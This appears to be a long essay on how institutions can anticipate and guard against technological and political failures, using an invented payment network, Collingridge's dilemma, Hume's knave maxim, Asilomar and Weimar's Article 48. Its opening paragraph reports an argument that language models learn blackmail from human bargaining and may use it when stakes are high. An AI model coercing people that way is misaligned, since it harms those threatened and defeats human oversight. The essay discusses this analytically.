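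Sornette and colleagues argue that language models learn from an enormous record of how people deal with one another, including treaties, contracts, threats and ultimatums. Most of it is cooperative, so models usually cooperate. But in learning how people bargain, they also learn blackmail, an extreme form of bargaining in which one side has nearly all the power and demands something in return for its silence. Further training on human feedback makes such behaviour less likely but does not remove what the model knows, so the behaviour can return when the stakes are high and there are few ways out. AI also acts faster and on a larger scale than people do, which removes delays and obstacles that used to limit the damage. Sornette and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to manage incentives and the settings in which AI is used, and call the hope of eliminating such behaviour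 through constraints "largely illusory".

The record contains both kindness and coercion, so in hindsight the theory can explain almost anything a model does. It becomes testable when it specifies which conditions lead to coercion. Researchers could vary how much power a model has over someone, or how many alternatives it has, and count how often it makes threats.

The structural point can also be shown without any theory of what models have learned. Suppose the invented country has ten million adults and five banks, and each bank screens account applicants with an AI system that wrongly refuses 1% of honest ones. If the five systems err independently, the chance that all five refuse the same honest person is one in ten billion, so practically everyone can open an account somewhere. If all five banks license the same system, they refuse the same 100,000 people, who then cannot use the payment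 network. A red team that tested any one bank would find a 1% error rate in both cases, because the difference lies in how the banks' choices combine.

Repairs can still help when the cause of a failure is structural. If the developer of the shared system cuts its error rate to 0.1%, the number of people shut out falls from 100,000 to 10,000. Sharing one system helps here, because a single repair reaches all five banks. Sornette and colleagues accept part of this, writing that constraints on models are "essential for reducing risk in many regimes". Bullwinkel and colleagues argue from experience that no system is completely secure, but that repeated testing and repair can make an attack cost more than it is worth. They expect some of today's attacks on AI to become less of a problem, as the buffer overflow did. This software fault was a serious problem in the early 2000s, but layered defences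 have since largely contained it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also reject the idea that engineering alone can guarantee safety, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. They still disagree about how much harm is left after repairs, and whether it grows. If a repair makes a failure ten times rarer while use of the system grows a hundredfold, there will be ten times as many failures. Buffer overflows are an encouraging precedent for faults that attackers exploit, but a weaker guide to the case of the 10,000 people without an account, since nobody is attacking them. A law requiring one bank to offer everyone a basic account, or a right to have a person review the refusal, would help them however good the screening became.

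### What each practice can ask the other

Majumdar and colleagues recommend a regular exchange in which people use knowledge of a system's surroundings to guide the testing of its parts, and use faults in the parts to reconsider the wider risks. The ministry could arrange a similar exchange between those running its rehearsals and the operator's red team.

The rehearsal in the border province raises several questions that the red team could answer within days. Can one employee close 40,000 accounts with a single command? Does anyone outside the company receive a warning? Could the operator let a closed account make payments to a court or a pharmacy, and could a thief abuse that exception? The players could only guess, and their guesses would shape the rest of the rehearsal.

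Red-team findings can also suggest what to rehearse. Suppose the red team discovers that a manager's stolen password is enough to close any number of accounts. The operator can stop the thief by requiring a second manager's approval. That would not stop two managers who are obeying the owner, so the next rehearsal could begin with both of them approving the closure. The red team might also find a fault in the terminals that will take six months to repair because someone has to visit every shop. The engineers know how to fix it, but they do not know whether to tell the shops before the work is finished, since a warning would also inform any thief who heard it. The ministry could rehearse that decision.

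## Whether to change a design before the failure appears

Suppose a rehearsal convinces the invented country's finance ministry that its payment network could cut off the pensions of people whose identity papers have lapsed. In this version of the story, the network has not opened yet, so nobody has lost a pension. The engineers could still change the design easily, but the minister would be paying to prevent something that may never happen.

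### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this predicament in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He adds that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

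*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why knowledge of a technology's effects comes late. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have built it into products, used it widely and arranged other things around it. Those steps also entrench it. If the ministry waits for better evidence about the network, it will get that evidence by letting shops and pensioners come to depend on it.

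Waiting does not guarantee knowledge either. Genus and Stirling mention the Kehoe problem, named after the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. His findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Leaded petrol was already on sale, so there was plenty of exposure to study, but a few experts dominated the research.

### An argument for acting early

Someone who wants the ministry to change the network before it opens could argue from three premises:

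1. Scenarios tell designers enough about possible failures to change what they ought to decide.
2. Changing a design early is cheaper than changing it once people depend on it.
3. The early change costs less than the harm the ministry can expect it to prevent.

If all three are true, the ministry should act now.

Collingridge's case studies of system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle support the claim that early change is cheaper. Such projects take a long time to build, come in large units, tie up a lot of capital and rely on specialised infrastructure, so mistakes are slow and expensive to correct. But these technologies are unusually inflexible. A rule in the payment network's central software might be almost as cheap to change in its tenth year as in its first, while replacing the terminals in every shop would be much more expensive by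 then.

Even a cheap early change can waste money if the failure was never likely. The ministry therefore needs to know how much a scenario should alter its estimate of the risk.

### How accurate a scenario study has to be

In the current design, the terminals refuse anyone whose papers have lapsed. For 10 million, the ministry could open offices where people can prove their identity another way. The failure would cost 100 million in hardship, emergency payments and lawsuits. Officials put its chance at 5%, judging by earlier systems. Assume the offices would prevent it completely.

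If the chance of failure is 5%, the ministry would spend 10 million to avoid an expected loss of 5 million, so it should wait. The offices are worth opening only if the chance of failure is above 10%.

The ministry then commissions a scenario study, which flags the design as dangerous. Suppose such studies flag 60% of the designs that would fail. The ministry also needs to know how often they flag harmless ones. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 similar designs, of which 50 would fail.

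| | Studies flag 20% of harmless designs | Studies flag 40% of harmless designs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged designs that would fail | 30 | 30 |
| Flagged designs that are harmless | 190 | 380 |
| Chance that a flagged design would fail | 30 in 220, about 14% | 30 in 410, about 7% |
| Better choice for a flagged design | Open the offices | Wait |

The minister might read the same story about a hungry pensioner in both cases, but the story justifies the spending only if studies of this kind flag fewer than about 28% of harmless designs.

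The saving is modest even with the more accurate study. Leaving all 1,000 designs alone would cost 5,000 million. Fixing the 220 flagged designs would cost 2,200 million, and the 20 failures that the studies missed would cost another 2,000 million. That saves 800 million, or 0.8 million per design, so a study that costs 1 million per design is not worth commissioning. If the studies wrongly flagged 40% of sound designs, fixing every flagged design would bring the total to 6,100 million, more than the cost of leaving all the designs alone.

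These results also depend on how well the offices work. If they prevented just half of the harm, they would be worth opening only if the chance of failure exceeded 20%, and even the more accurate study does not raise the estimated chance that far.

The two accuracy rates are hard to measure. Once a ministry changes a flagged design, nobody can observe whether the original would have failed. Researchers would learn most from flagged designs that went ahead unchanged, but designers may have left those alone because the warnings looked weak. Researchers could run a fairer test by writing scenarios for systems that are about to open, withholding them from the designers, and comparing them with what happens later. Withholding the scenarios would be acceptable only where the possible harm was small.

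### When "if" becomes "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that ethical debate about nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, was mostly about false alarms and false hopes. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes how a writer starts with a condition and then quietly drops it. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Without any new evidence about ageing, this then becomes the claim that anyone who doubts today that the research will succeed is an accomplice to murder.

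Extrapolation can also hide the "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell words on a screen by concentrating. The spelling speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, four years later, and the minutes suggested that at "a similar rate" of progress it might approach natural speech by 2020. It would reach about 170 bits a minute, or 22 letters, by then if it grew by the same amount every year, but more than a million bits if it kept multiplying by 20 every four years. Speech would need several thousand bits a minute, so the two measurements gave no real support for the 2020 date.

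Nordmann also objected that ethical concern is limited, and that people who direct it at remote possibilities neglect technologies already in use. One of his examples was deep-brain stimulation, which can relieve tremor or severe depression but also gives a device power over a patient's mood.

He did not object to all thinking about the future. With global warming, people first checked that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. The scenario about lapsed papers is much closer to this case than to the immortality scenario. It needs no new invention, and officials can check most of its steps by finding out how many people's papers lapse each year, how long replacements take and whether the terminals make exceptions. Many of the societal failures in earlier sections are like this, because they combine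 familiar things in a harmful way.

Nordmann's standard can also screen out real dangers. He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for writing in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence rests on a big assumption that could well prove false. Nordmann thought this slid from "we cannot rule it out" to "it is as likely as not". But Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which looks like sensible advice now that companies are openly trying to build such systems. A ministry that ignored every scenario involving an uncertain breakthrough would get fewer false alarms, but its studies would also flag fewer than 60% of real failures.

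Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied to Nordmann in 2008. According to King, Whitaker and Jones's reconstruction in *Speculative Ethics*, she argued that ethicists ought to consider future possibilities because some remote ones could do great harm or great good, and people cannot avoid the harms or pursue the goods without working out which are which. Otherwise ethicists could only respond to problems that had arrived or were about to, and would have no part in deciding where research should go.

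King and colleagues accept that some remote possibilities deserve attention, but object that the argument does not identify which ones, and nobody can examine every imaginable future. Roache had pointed out that a rescue team will search for a child trapped in a cave even when it probably won't find the child alive. King and colleagues reply that if children were trapped in several caves and there were too few rescuers, the team should start where it has the best chance of success. This is reasonable when each cave holds one child. But if one cave held twenty children with a 10% chance of survival and another held one child with a 50% chance, the team could expect to save more lives in the first cave. Likewise, if the failure in the ministry's case would cost 1,000 million instead of 100 million, the offices would be worth opening if the chance of failure were anything above 1%.

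Taken to an extreme, this reasoning would justify stopping any project for which someone could imagine a sufficiently terrible outcome. King and colleagues give the example of a laboratory chemical that might conceivably start a chain reaction and destroy the ozone layer. If a non-zero chance of catastrophe were enough to justify a ban, chemists could not make anything. Such a rule would also give inconsistent advice, since someone could imagine a catastrophe that only a new chemical would prevent. A planner needs some evidence that the harm is more likely with the project than without it.

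The dispute about antibiotics suggests where to find such evidence. Roache argued that focusing on current problems would leave society unprepared for bacteria that no antibiotic can kill. King and colleagues answered that resistance was already a current problem, and had been since at least the 1957–58 influenza pandemic, when penicillin-resistant bacteria made many patients sicker. Both points favour preparing for the complete failure of antibiotics, because partial failures have already shown how it could happen. The ministry could also look for partial failures, for example by finding out how many people have lost access to a bank account because their papers had lapsed.

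Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, takes a middle position. He thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies if those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge they are relying on, but that it should not count as applied ethics. He later worked with the researcher Wenzel Mehnert on a way of studying visions of the future as products of the present. *Hermeneutic technology assessment* (Mehnert and Grunwald, 2024) starts from the fact that people can only imagine the future using today's knowledge, values, hopes and fears. If the payment network's brochures show only young people holding phones, the ministry can already ask why there are no pensioners in them. The answer may show whom the designers forgot, but the minister will need other evidence to decide whether to spend 10 million.

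Other researchers have tried to set standards for this kind of work. *From Nano to Quantum* reports that Nordmann and a colleague, Arie Rip, wanted a "reality check" on the promises made for a technology before any ethical debate about it. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* recommends that researchers say openly that they are speculating, base their work on solid science and admit which values they take for granted. A scenario that meets these standards is easier to dispute, which should help remove some false alarms.

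### The case for waiting

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that trying to prevent harm in advance can make people less safe. He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority predicts and prevents dangers, with resilience, in which a society relies on its capacity to absorb and recover from harm, including harm nobody foresaw. He thought resilience was usually better but agreed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm.

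One of his reasons was that people make things safer mainly through trial and error. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political thought, he observed that rules requiring everyone to follow the safest known practice stop anyone from finding a safer one. He also warned that if governments ban a slightly toxic chemical that has been used for a long time, manufacturers may replace it with one that nobody knows much about.

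The ministry's offices could be that kind of replacement. Forgers might find it easier to deceive a clerk than a terminal. If there is a 4% chance that they succeed and cause a loss of 100 million, the expected cost of the offices rises from 10 million to 14 million. That is slightly more than the 13.6 million the ministry can expect to save by fixing a design that the more accurate study has flagged.

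Wildavsky also pointed out that safety measures use up money that could have protected people in other ways, since wealthier people can afford better food, homes and medical care. According to *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, his minimum test was that every safety rule should save more people than it kills. The test is reasonable, but it does not favour waiting in general, because delay can kill people too. An official would have to estimate both the deaths caused by acting and the deaths caused by waiting.

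A few days after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) considered in *Trial Without Error* whether the accident disproved his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought it did not, because the accident suggested that risk is part of life. He could have said the same after an accident of any size, so his reply does not help in deciding which errors a society can withstand.

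In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined conditions so precarious that the slightest mistake could spread and cause a catastrophe. People would then need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from, instead of reacting to events.

Trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it and can reverse it. Phasing out leaded petrol could not undo the harm to children, and the town that lost its buses might never have noticed its mistake. Having many separate trials also helps. If a hundred shops each try a different way to take payments during an outage, most of the errors will be small and the other shops can copy whatever works. A country with a single payment network tries one design at a time, and everyone is exposed to its errors.

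The people who bear the cost of an error may not be the ones who benefit from the trial. A 1988 Cato Institute review of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* called the book an excellent polemic and noted that technologies are least acceptable when a few unlucky people bear the costs. The reviewer suggested spreading the financial loss, and was surprised that Wildavsky criticised the courts' compensation system, which does that. Compensation could repay a pensioner's lost income, but if she had stopped buying medicine for three months, it might come too late to restore her health.

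### Designs that people can reverse

Besides opening the offices or waiting, the ministry could put the identity check in the central software instead of in every terminal, so that an official could switch it off within a day. Suppose this costs an extra 2 million and reduces the cost of the failure from 100 million to 30 million, because people would lose their payments for days instead of months. The table gives the costs in millions.

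| Option | Cost now | Cost if the failure happens | Expected total at a 5% chance | Expected total at a 13.6% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 100 | 5 | 13.6 |
| Open the offices | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Add the switch | 2 | 30 | 3.5 | 6.1 |

The switch is the cheapest option whenever the chance of failure is between about 3% and 27%, so officials don't need to agree on the exact figure. If only the less accurate study were available, they would choose the switch whether or not the study flagged the design, so the study wouldn't be worth paying for.

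This was close to Collingridge's answer to his dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma often neglect his remedies. He wanted decision-makers to keep other options open and prefer technologies that still work tolerably well after a mistake. He also wanted a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. If nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because abandoning it loses less. Many small units are easier to change than a few large ones, though some economies of scale are lost.

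Preparing for the future can make a system less flexible. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which energy planners make generous forecasts of growth in demand and build large power stations in case it comes. Consumers then use more energy because more is available, which seems to confirm the forecast. Because the planners count only a shortage as an error, they keep expanding the same system and never find out how well a more varied or efficient one would have worked.

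Reversible designs have limits. De Jong (2025) points out in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* that designers need some foresight to know what to make adjustable. The ministry's switch helps only because somebody thought of lapsed papers before the engineers built the terminals. De Jong adds that flexibility often amounts to periodic reviews with no real ability to change course. Some harms also happen too fast or go too deep for later adjustment. A large enough quantum computer, for example, could break the codes that protect much of today's communication.

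The need for foresight may be the best argument for using scenarios at this stage. A scenario too weak to justify spending 10 million on offices can still show which part of the design needs a switch, and if the scenario is wrong, the ministry has wasted only 2 million.

A switch also needs someone willing to use it. The official in charge may hesitate because they approved the identity rule or fear being blamed if fraud increases. Parliament could deal with this by making the rule lapse after three years unless members vote to renew it. The rule's supporters would then have to explain why it should continue, instead of the people it excludes having to campaign for its repeal. Parliament could also require the supporters to publish the number of people the terminals have refused.

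The vote on renewing the rule will be a formality if nobody can manage without it by then. If every bank has dismissed the staff who could check identity by hand, members will renew the rule however many people it has excluded. To prevent this, the ministry would have to pay some banks to keep those staff for the first three years. Expiry dates also discourage investment, since a firm may not buy equipment that could soon be useless. Expiry dates are a poor choice for protections that weaker groups rely on, which is one reason constitutions make some rules hard to change.

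### Attempts to act on foresight

The Human Genome Project, which finished decoding the human genome in 2003, spent 5% of its budget studying the ethical, legal and social effects of genetic knowledge. Among other things, the researchers examined whether employers and health insurers would use genetic information fairly. King and colleagues, though generally sceptical of speculation, think this early work was beneficial because it allowed people to write suitable guidelines and laws in time.

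The scientific predictions made at the time did much worse. In a 1999 lecture, the geneticist Francis Collins imagined a 23-year-old in 2010 who takes a set of genetic tests and receives drugs matched to the results to lower the risk of heart disease. Medicine had not reached that point by 2010. The legal work was still useful because it did not depend on Collins's date. An employer can misuse a genetic test even if the test is poor at predicting disease. Designers can look for similar changes that would be worth making even if much of the scenario turned out to be wrong.

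Anticipating a failure did more harm in nanotechnology. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that copy themselves until they have turned the world into "grey goo". The image shaped public opinion for years, and by 2004 Drexler was complaining that the fear was interfering with research. King and colleagues think it probably also distracted ethicists from more immediate problems, such as whether nanomaterials are toxic, but they don't measure how much. Most of the harm came from the publicity. The remedy itself would have done fairly little, since Drexler had concluded that manufacturing at this scale does not require self-copying machines, so governments could simply prohibit them.

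Designers now have many methods for this work, such as the techno-moral scenario, which describes how a technology and people's moral views might change together. De Jong reports that no method has become dominant, and suggests choosing one according to how far the technology has developed on NASA's nine-level scale of technical maturity. At levels one to three, when a technology is little more than an idea or a laboratory result, people should mainly examine the promises made for it and who is making them. From level four they can begin to study the consequences of particular devices, and by level seven they should do so in detail.

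De Jong allows exceptions when the possible harm is catastrophic and the technology shows some sign of being feasible. She places quantum computing at the lowest three levels but thinks its threat to encryption justifies studying the consequences now. Her proposal sensibly combines Nordmann's concern about evidence with Roache's concern about severity, but she has so far tried it on only one family of technologies.

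The scale would be less useful to the invented ministry, because it measures how mature a technology is, not how much people depend on it. Payment terminals would already have been at level nine for years when the first shop refused cash. The pensioner's problem arises from the combination of a familiar terminal, an old identity rule and a newly closed bank branch, so the ministry would have to look at all three to find it.

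## Designing institutions for the worst case

The switch that suspends the identity check protects pensioners only while the person controlling it wants them to be paid. A later minister could use the same central software to cut off towns that vote for the opposition. The engineers cannot know who will be minister in twenty years, so they have to decide how bad a minister to plan for.

### Hume's knave

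In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who cares only about private interest. He called this assumption "false in fact", but he thought that people behave worse in politics than in private life, because a party will approve of whatever its members do for it. Majority voting adds to the problem. If self-interest sways 51 members of a senate of 100, the senate acts as if all 100 were selfish.

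The argument for following the maxim is that bad rulers are possible, and safeguards must exist before they arrive because a knave in office will not create any. A country also loses little by having safeguards while its rulers are good. In another essay, included in Econlib's *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, Hume wrote that absolute governments must depend heavily on who runs them, but that a free government would be absurd if its checks had no real influence.

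The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule rejects designing constitutions for the worst case, but in *Precautionary Constitutionalism* he first makes the best argument for it that he can. Designers might think that a bad official does more harm than a good one does good, and so give bad officials extra weight. If they have no idea how many officials will be bad, they could use the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) report a similar argument, that harm grows disproportionately as behaviour gets further from the ideal, so planning for average behaviour is not enough.

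Suppose parliament in the invented country requires a judge's approval before anyone can close more than 100 accounts in a day. The delay lets some fraud continue, which costs 1 million a year. A malicious minister could do 100 million of harm in a year by closing accounts, and the judge would prevent it. The rule is worth having if the chance of such a minister in any year is above 1%. Someone using maximin would ignore that chance and adopt the rule because losing 1 million is better than losing 100 million.

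Hume's essay is less strict than his maxim. He observed that the House of Commons could have taken over the whole British government, because only the Commons could grant money. He thought the Commons held back because the Crown had many well-paid offices to give away, and most members did better by staying on good terms with the Crown. Critics called this corruption. Hume replied that they should have asked how much influence the Crown needed to restrain the Commons, instead of treating all such influence as a threat to liberty.

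### The risks of precautions

Vermeule (2014), in *The Constitution of Risk*, argues that all constitutional design should work this way. The chapter *Optimizing Constitutionalism* groups the objections to precautions into four kinds. A precaution may be futile, because the people it restrains can ignore it. It may endanger other goods. It may be perverse, causing the harm it was meant to prevent. Or it may be unnecessary, because courts can deal with abuses after they happen.

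Several of these objections came up when Americans debated their constitution in 1787 and 1788. Its opponents, the Antifederalists, imagined a ruler using a permanent army to seize power, and wanted to ban such armies in peacetime. Alexander Hamilton answered that uprisings had forced Pennsylvania and Massachusetts to keep troops, so a written ban would not survive an emergency. He also warned that a country without an army would invite invasion. If fear of an army led people to reject the constitution, he argued, the separate states would arm against one another and their governments would drift towards monarchy.

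The final text allowed an army but let Congress fund it for only two years at a time. Vermeule notes that the federal government did not regularly maintain permanent armies until after the Civil War, which suggests that the ban was unnecessary. This is fairly weak evidence, since the two-year limit was itself a precaution and may have helped. The Antifederalists had more success with their demand for a bill of rights, which they also defended as protection against future rulers.

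The same objections change the calculation about closing accounts. If the judge gives in to the minister half the time, the rule is worth having only if the chance of a malicious minister is above 2%. If waiting for the judge also slows the response to cyberattacks, at an average cost of another 3 million a year, the figure rises to 8%. Maximin becomes useless if the precaution could also lead to the worst outcome. For example, if nobody can appeal against a closure once a judge has approved it, a minister who controlled the judges could shut people out for good, so the worst outcome is at least as bad with the precaution as without it.

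Vermeule's main example of a perverse precaution is the separation of powers. Dividing power between a president and a legislature is supposed to prevent dictatorship, but it can also block reforms until the public accepts a dictator who promises to remove the obstacles. Some political scientists find support for this in Latin America. Others reply that unstable countries were more likely to choose presidential systems, which would produce the same pattern. Vermeule calls the possibility remote, and the legal scholar Turley, reviewing the book, complains that he returns to it repeatedly. Turley is also highly sceptical of Vermeule's preference for flexibility over firm precautions.

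Vermeule needs only the weaker claim that a precaution can itself have terrible outcomes, and he seems right about that. But a disaster from taking the precaution and a disaster from omitting it may not be equally likely. Designers still have to estimate which is more likely, and they may have little evidence.

Vermeule instead recommends what the economist Albert Hirschman called the "mature position", which holds that acting and not acting both carry risks and that people should assess and guard against both. He admits that this may sound banal, but thinks it is useful mainly for excluding arguments that mention the dangers on only one side. He also accepts that a balanced assessment will sometimes favour a strict precaution. Supporters of precaution reply that officials are too optimistic, so a cautious rule corrects for their bias. Vermeule answers that officials can be just as optimistic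 about what a precaution will achieve.

Courts, like any remedy applied after the fact, can correct abuses only if the failure leaves them usable. In the border province, residents could not sue because the court accepted its fee only through the network that had excluded them.

### Whether distrust creates knaves

Another objection to Hume is that people behave as badly as they are expected to. The economist Bruno Frey argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that laws based on distrust can destroy citizens' and politicians' goodwill towards the state. Vermeule describes several ways this could happen. Heavy penalties may lead honest officials to think that cheating is common, and they may then stop making an effort because they don't want to be the only ones who do. Constant monitoring may also discourage honest people from taking office, leaving more places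 for the dishonest.

The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay if parents were late. After four weeks of counting late parents, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The fine ended without explanation at the start of week 17. These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published figures:

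| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled after the fine was introduced and did not fall when the fine ended. In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, Bowles (2008) thinks the fine weakened parents' sense of obligation to the teachers and led them to see lateness as something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini preferred the explanation that parents had been unsure what would happen if they were late too often, because the contract did not mention lateness. Some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. Parents then learned from the fine that the worst they faced was paying 10 shekels.

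The difference matters for constitutions. If Bowles is right, punishing officials may make honest ones worse. If Gneezy and Rustichini are right, the problem was that the penalty was known and small, and a designer could fix it by making the penalty larger. The counts of late parents are consistent with both explanations. Online survey experiments have since failed to reproduce the effect. People asked to imagine the situation expected a fine to make them more punctual, and went back to their earlier behaviour once it ended. What people say about an imaginary fine may differ from what they do when they face a real one, but the result is still a reason not to base a theory of government on a study of ten day-care centres.

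Bowles had more evidence, as his review covered 41 experiments. In one, villagers in Colombia who depended on forest resources played a game in which each person gained by taking more from a shared forest, though the group lost. At first they took much less than pure self-interest would suggest. Groups that were then allowed to talk took even less. Others faced a limit enforced by a fine too small to make obeying the limit profitable. They kept close to the limit for two rounds, but by the last three they were acting almost entirely out of self-interest.

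However, not every safeguard signals distrust. In a German experiment that Bowles describes, an "investor" sent money to another player, asked for some back, and could threaten a fine if the player returned too little. Threatening the fine reduced the amount returned by 38% when the investor had asked for most of the gains, but by only 8% when the investor had asked for an equal split. The recipients seem to have objected more to the greed than to the penalty. In another experiment, Japanese students cooperated more when they knew that others who failed to cooperate would be punished, although their own incentives were unchanged. They were apparently willing to help but didn't want to be exploited.

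A survey that Frey co-wrote found evidence that incentives can strengthen good motives as well as weaken them. Frey also wanted a constitution strict enough to deter exploitation, so he disagrees with Hume mostly about how to achieve that. Requiring a judge's approval for every large closure, whoever requests it, should offend honest officials much less than requiring one distrusted department to report its movements every day. Most of these experiments lasted a few hours and involved students or villagers playing for money, so they provide little evidence about how ministers behave after ten years under a constitution.

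### Imagined failures that changed a design

The control of nuclear weapons is a clearer example of worst-case design. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND studied how a nuclear weapon might explode through mechanical faults, human error or deliberate, unauthorised acts by someone with access to it. They warned that a good safety record proved little about the future, and suggested remedies including coded locks. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

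The study probably helped persuade officials to consider locks, but other events did too. In March 1958 an American bomber accidentally dropped an atomic bomb on South Carolina. The bomb's conventional explosive went off, but its nuclear core was not inside. Late in 1960, members of Congress visited bases in Europe and were alarmed to see how few American guards stood between allied forces and American weapons. Kennedy's order covered the weapons that had worried them, but the navy's submarine missiles went without similar locks for decades. If the RAND scenario had been the main cause, the locks would probably have spread more evenly across the arsenal.

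Some commanders opposed the locks for the kind of reason Vermeule gives, fearing that a weapon might fail when a president ordered its use. Engineers could reduce that danger by testing the locks in peacetime. The locks also did not depend on judging anyone's character, since loyal and disloyal officers would both need the code.

Before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the economist Thomas Schelling and others had suggested a direct link between Washington and Moscow, usually called the hotline, because they could imagine a war starting through a misunderstanding. Neither government built it then. During the crisis, messages between the two leaders took hours to send, decode and translate, and Moscow broadcast its final offer on public radio to save time. The two governments agreed on the link the following June. The earlier scenarios meant that a proposal was ready, but it seems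 to have taken the near miss to persuade both sides to act.

The precautions agreed at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, relied more on imagination. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg planned an experiment that would have put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody had fallen ill, but some scientists imagined the bacteria escaping and spreading. In 1974 a group led by Berg asked colleagues to pause certain kinds of work. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar and agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. For riskier work they wanted sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

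No accident had occurred, so without the imagined escape it is hard to see why the scientists would have stopped. They were also unusually well placed to act, because they ran the experiments and the government agency that paid for much of the work could enforce the rules. The agency relaxed its guidelines within a few years as experience accumulated.

No dangerous organism escaped, but this does not show that the precautions were needed. Many biologists came to think the original risk had been small. The rules delayed some research but did not become permanent, so if they were a mistake, they did fairly little harm. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda and planned for the worst accident they could prevent in their own laboratories, which was a more manageable problem than misuse of their discovery by others.

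### A safeguard that became a route to failure

Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 shows what can happen when designers imagine one failure and overlook another. Germany had just been through a revolution and several armed uprisings. Article 48 let the president take emergency measures, use the army and suspend seven basic rights if public order was seriously disturbed. The president had to inform parliament, the Reichstag, which could cancel the measures. The article called for a law to fill in the details, but the Reichstag never passed one.

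Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used Article 48 more than 100 times, first against uprisings and later during the hyperinflation of 1923. He supported the republic, which survived, but his successor, Paul von Hindenburg, was a monarchist. When the Reichstag cancelled an emergency decree containing the government's budget in July 1930, Hindenburg used another article to dissolve the Reichstag, then issued the budget by decree again. In 1932 the Reichstag passed only five laws, while the president issued about sixty emergency decrees. After the Reichstag building burned in February 1933, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and Hitler's government used it to arrest its opponents.

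Article 48 was only part of the cause. Germany was in a deep depression, and by 1932 most deputies belonged to parties that opposed the republic, so the Reichstag could hardly have governed well without the decrees. Hitler's power to make laws by himself came from a separate act, which the Reichstag passed in March 1933 after the arrest of many Communist deputies. But the article got politicians and the public used to government by decree, and it gave the arrests of 1933 a legal form. A president without it would have had to break the law openly, which some judges and officers might have resisted.

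The Weimar constitution's drafters prepared for people who would cause disorder in the streets, but not for a president who would abuse his office. They wrote the president's powers with Ebert in mind, and Hindenburg later held the same powers. Hume had seen this difficulty with the British Crown. When a single person holds a power, the same amount can be too much in one person's hands and too little in another's.

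The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that emergency powers lapse unless the legislature renews them, by a larger majority each time. In Germany, by contrast, a decree stayed in force unless the Reichstag cancelled it, and Hindenburg could dissolve the Reichstag for doing so. Vermeule objects that members might grant emergency powers more readily if they knew that a harder vote was coming. That could well happen at the first vote, but it would matter less by the third or fourth, when a minority could end the powers by blocking renewal, provided that the president could not dissolve the legislature before it voted.

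### When to plan for the worst

Worst-case design is easiest to justify when a failure would be too large or too permanent to learn from. Wildavsky also stopped relying on trial and error in such cases. Examples include an accidental nuclear explosion and the loss of the elections and courts through which a country corrects its other mistakes. For smaller failures, a ministry can usually wait for evidence or choose the cheap, reversible designs discussed earlier.

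The safeguard also has to keep working when the people in charge want it to stop. A warhead lock does this physically. In a constitution, someone other than the people in charge must have the power to enforce the safeguard and a reason to do so. Hamilton recognised this when he dismissed bans that existed only on paper. The Reichstag had the formal power to cancel a decree, but the president could punish it for doing so.

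Designers should then apply Hume's maxim to the safeguard itself. Locks and containment rules mostly stop people from doing things, so a knave who controls them can cause delay but gains little new power. Article 48, by contrast, let one person do things that the constitution otherwise forbade. Such powers are sometimes necessary, but they need much tighter limits than a lock does, and an expiry date that their holder cannot extend.

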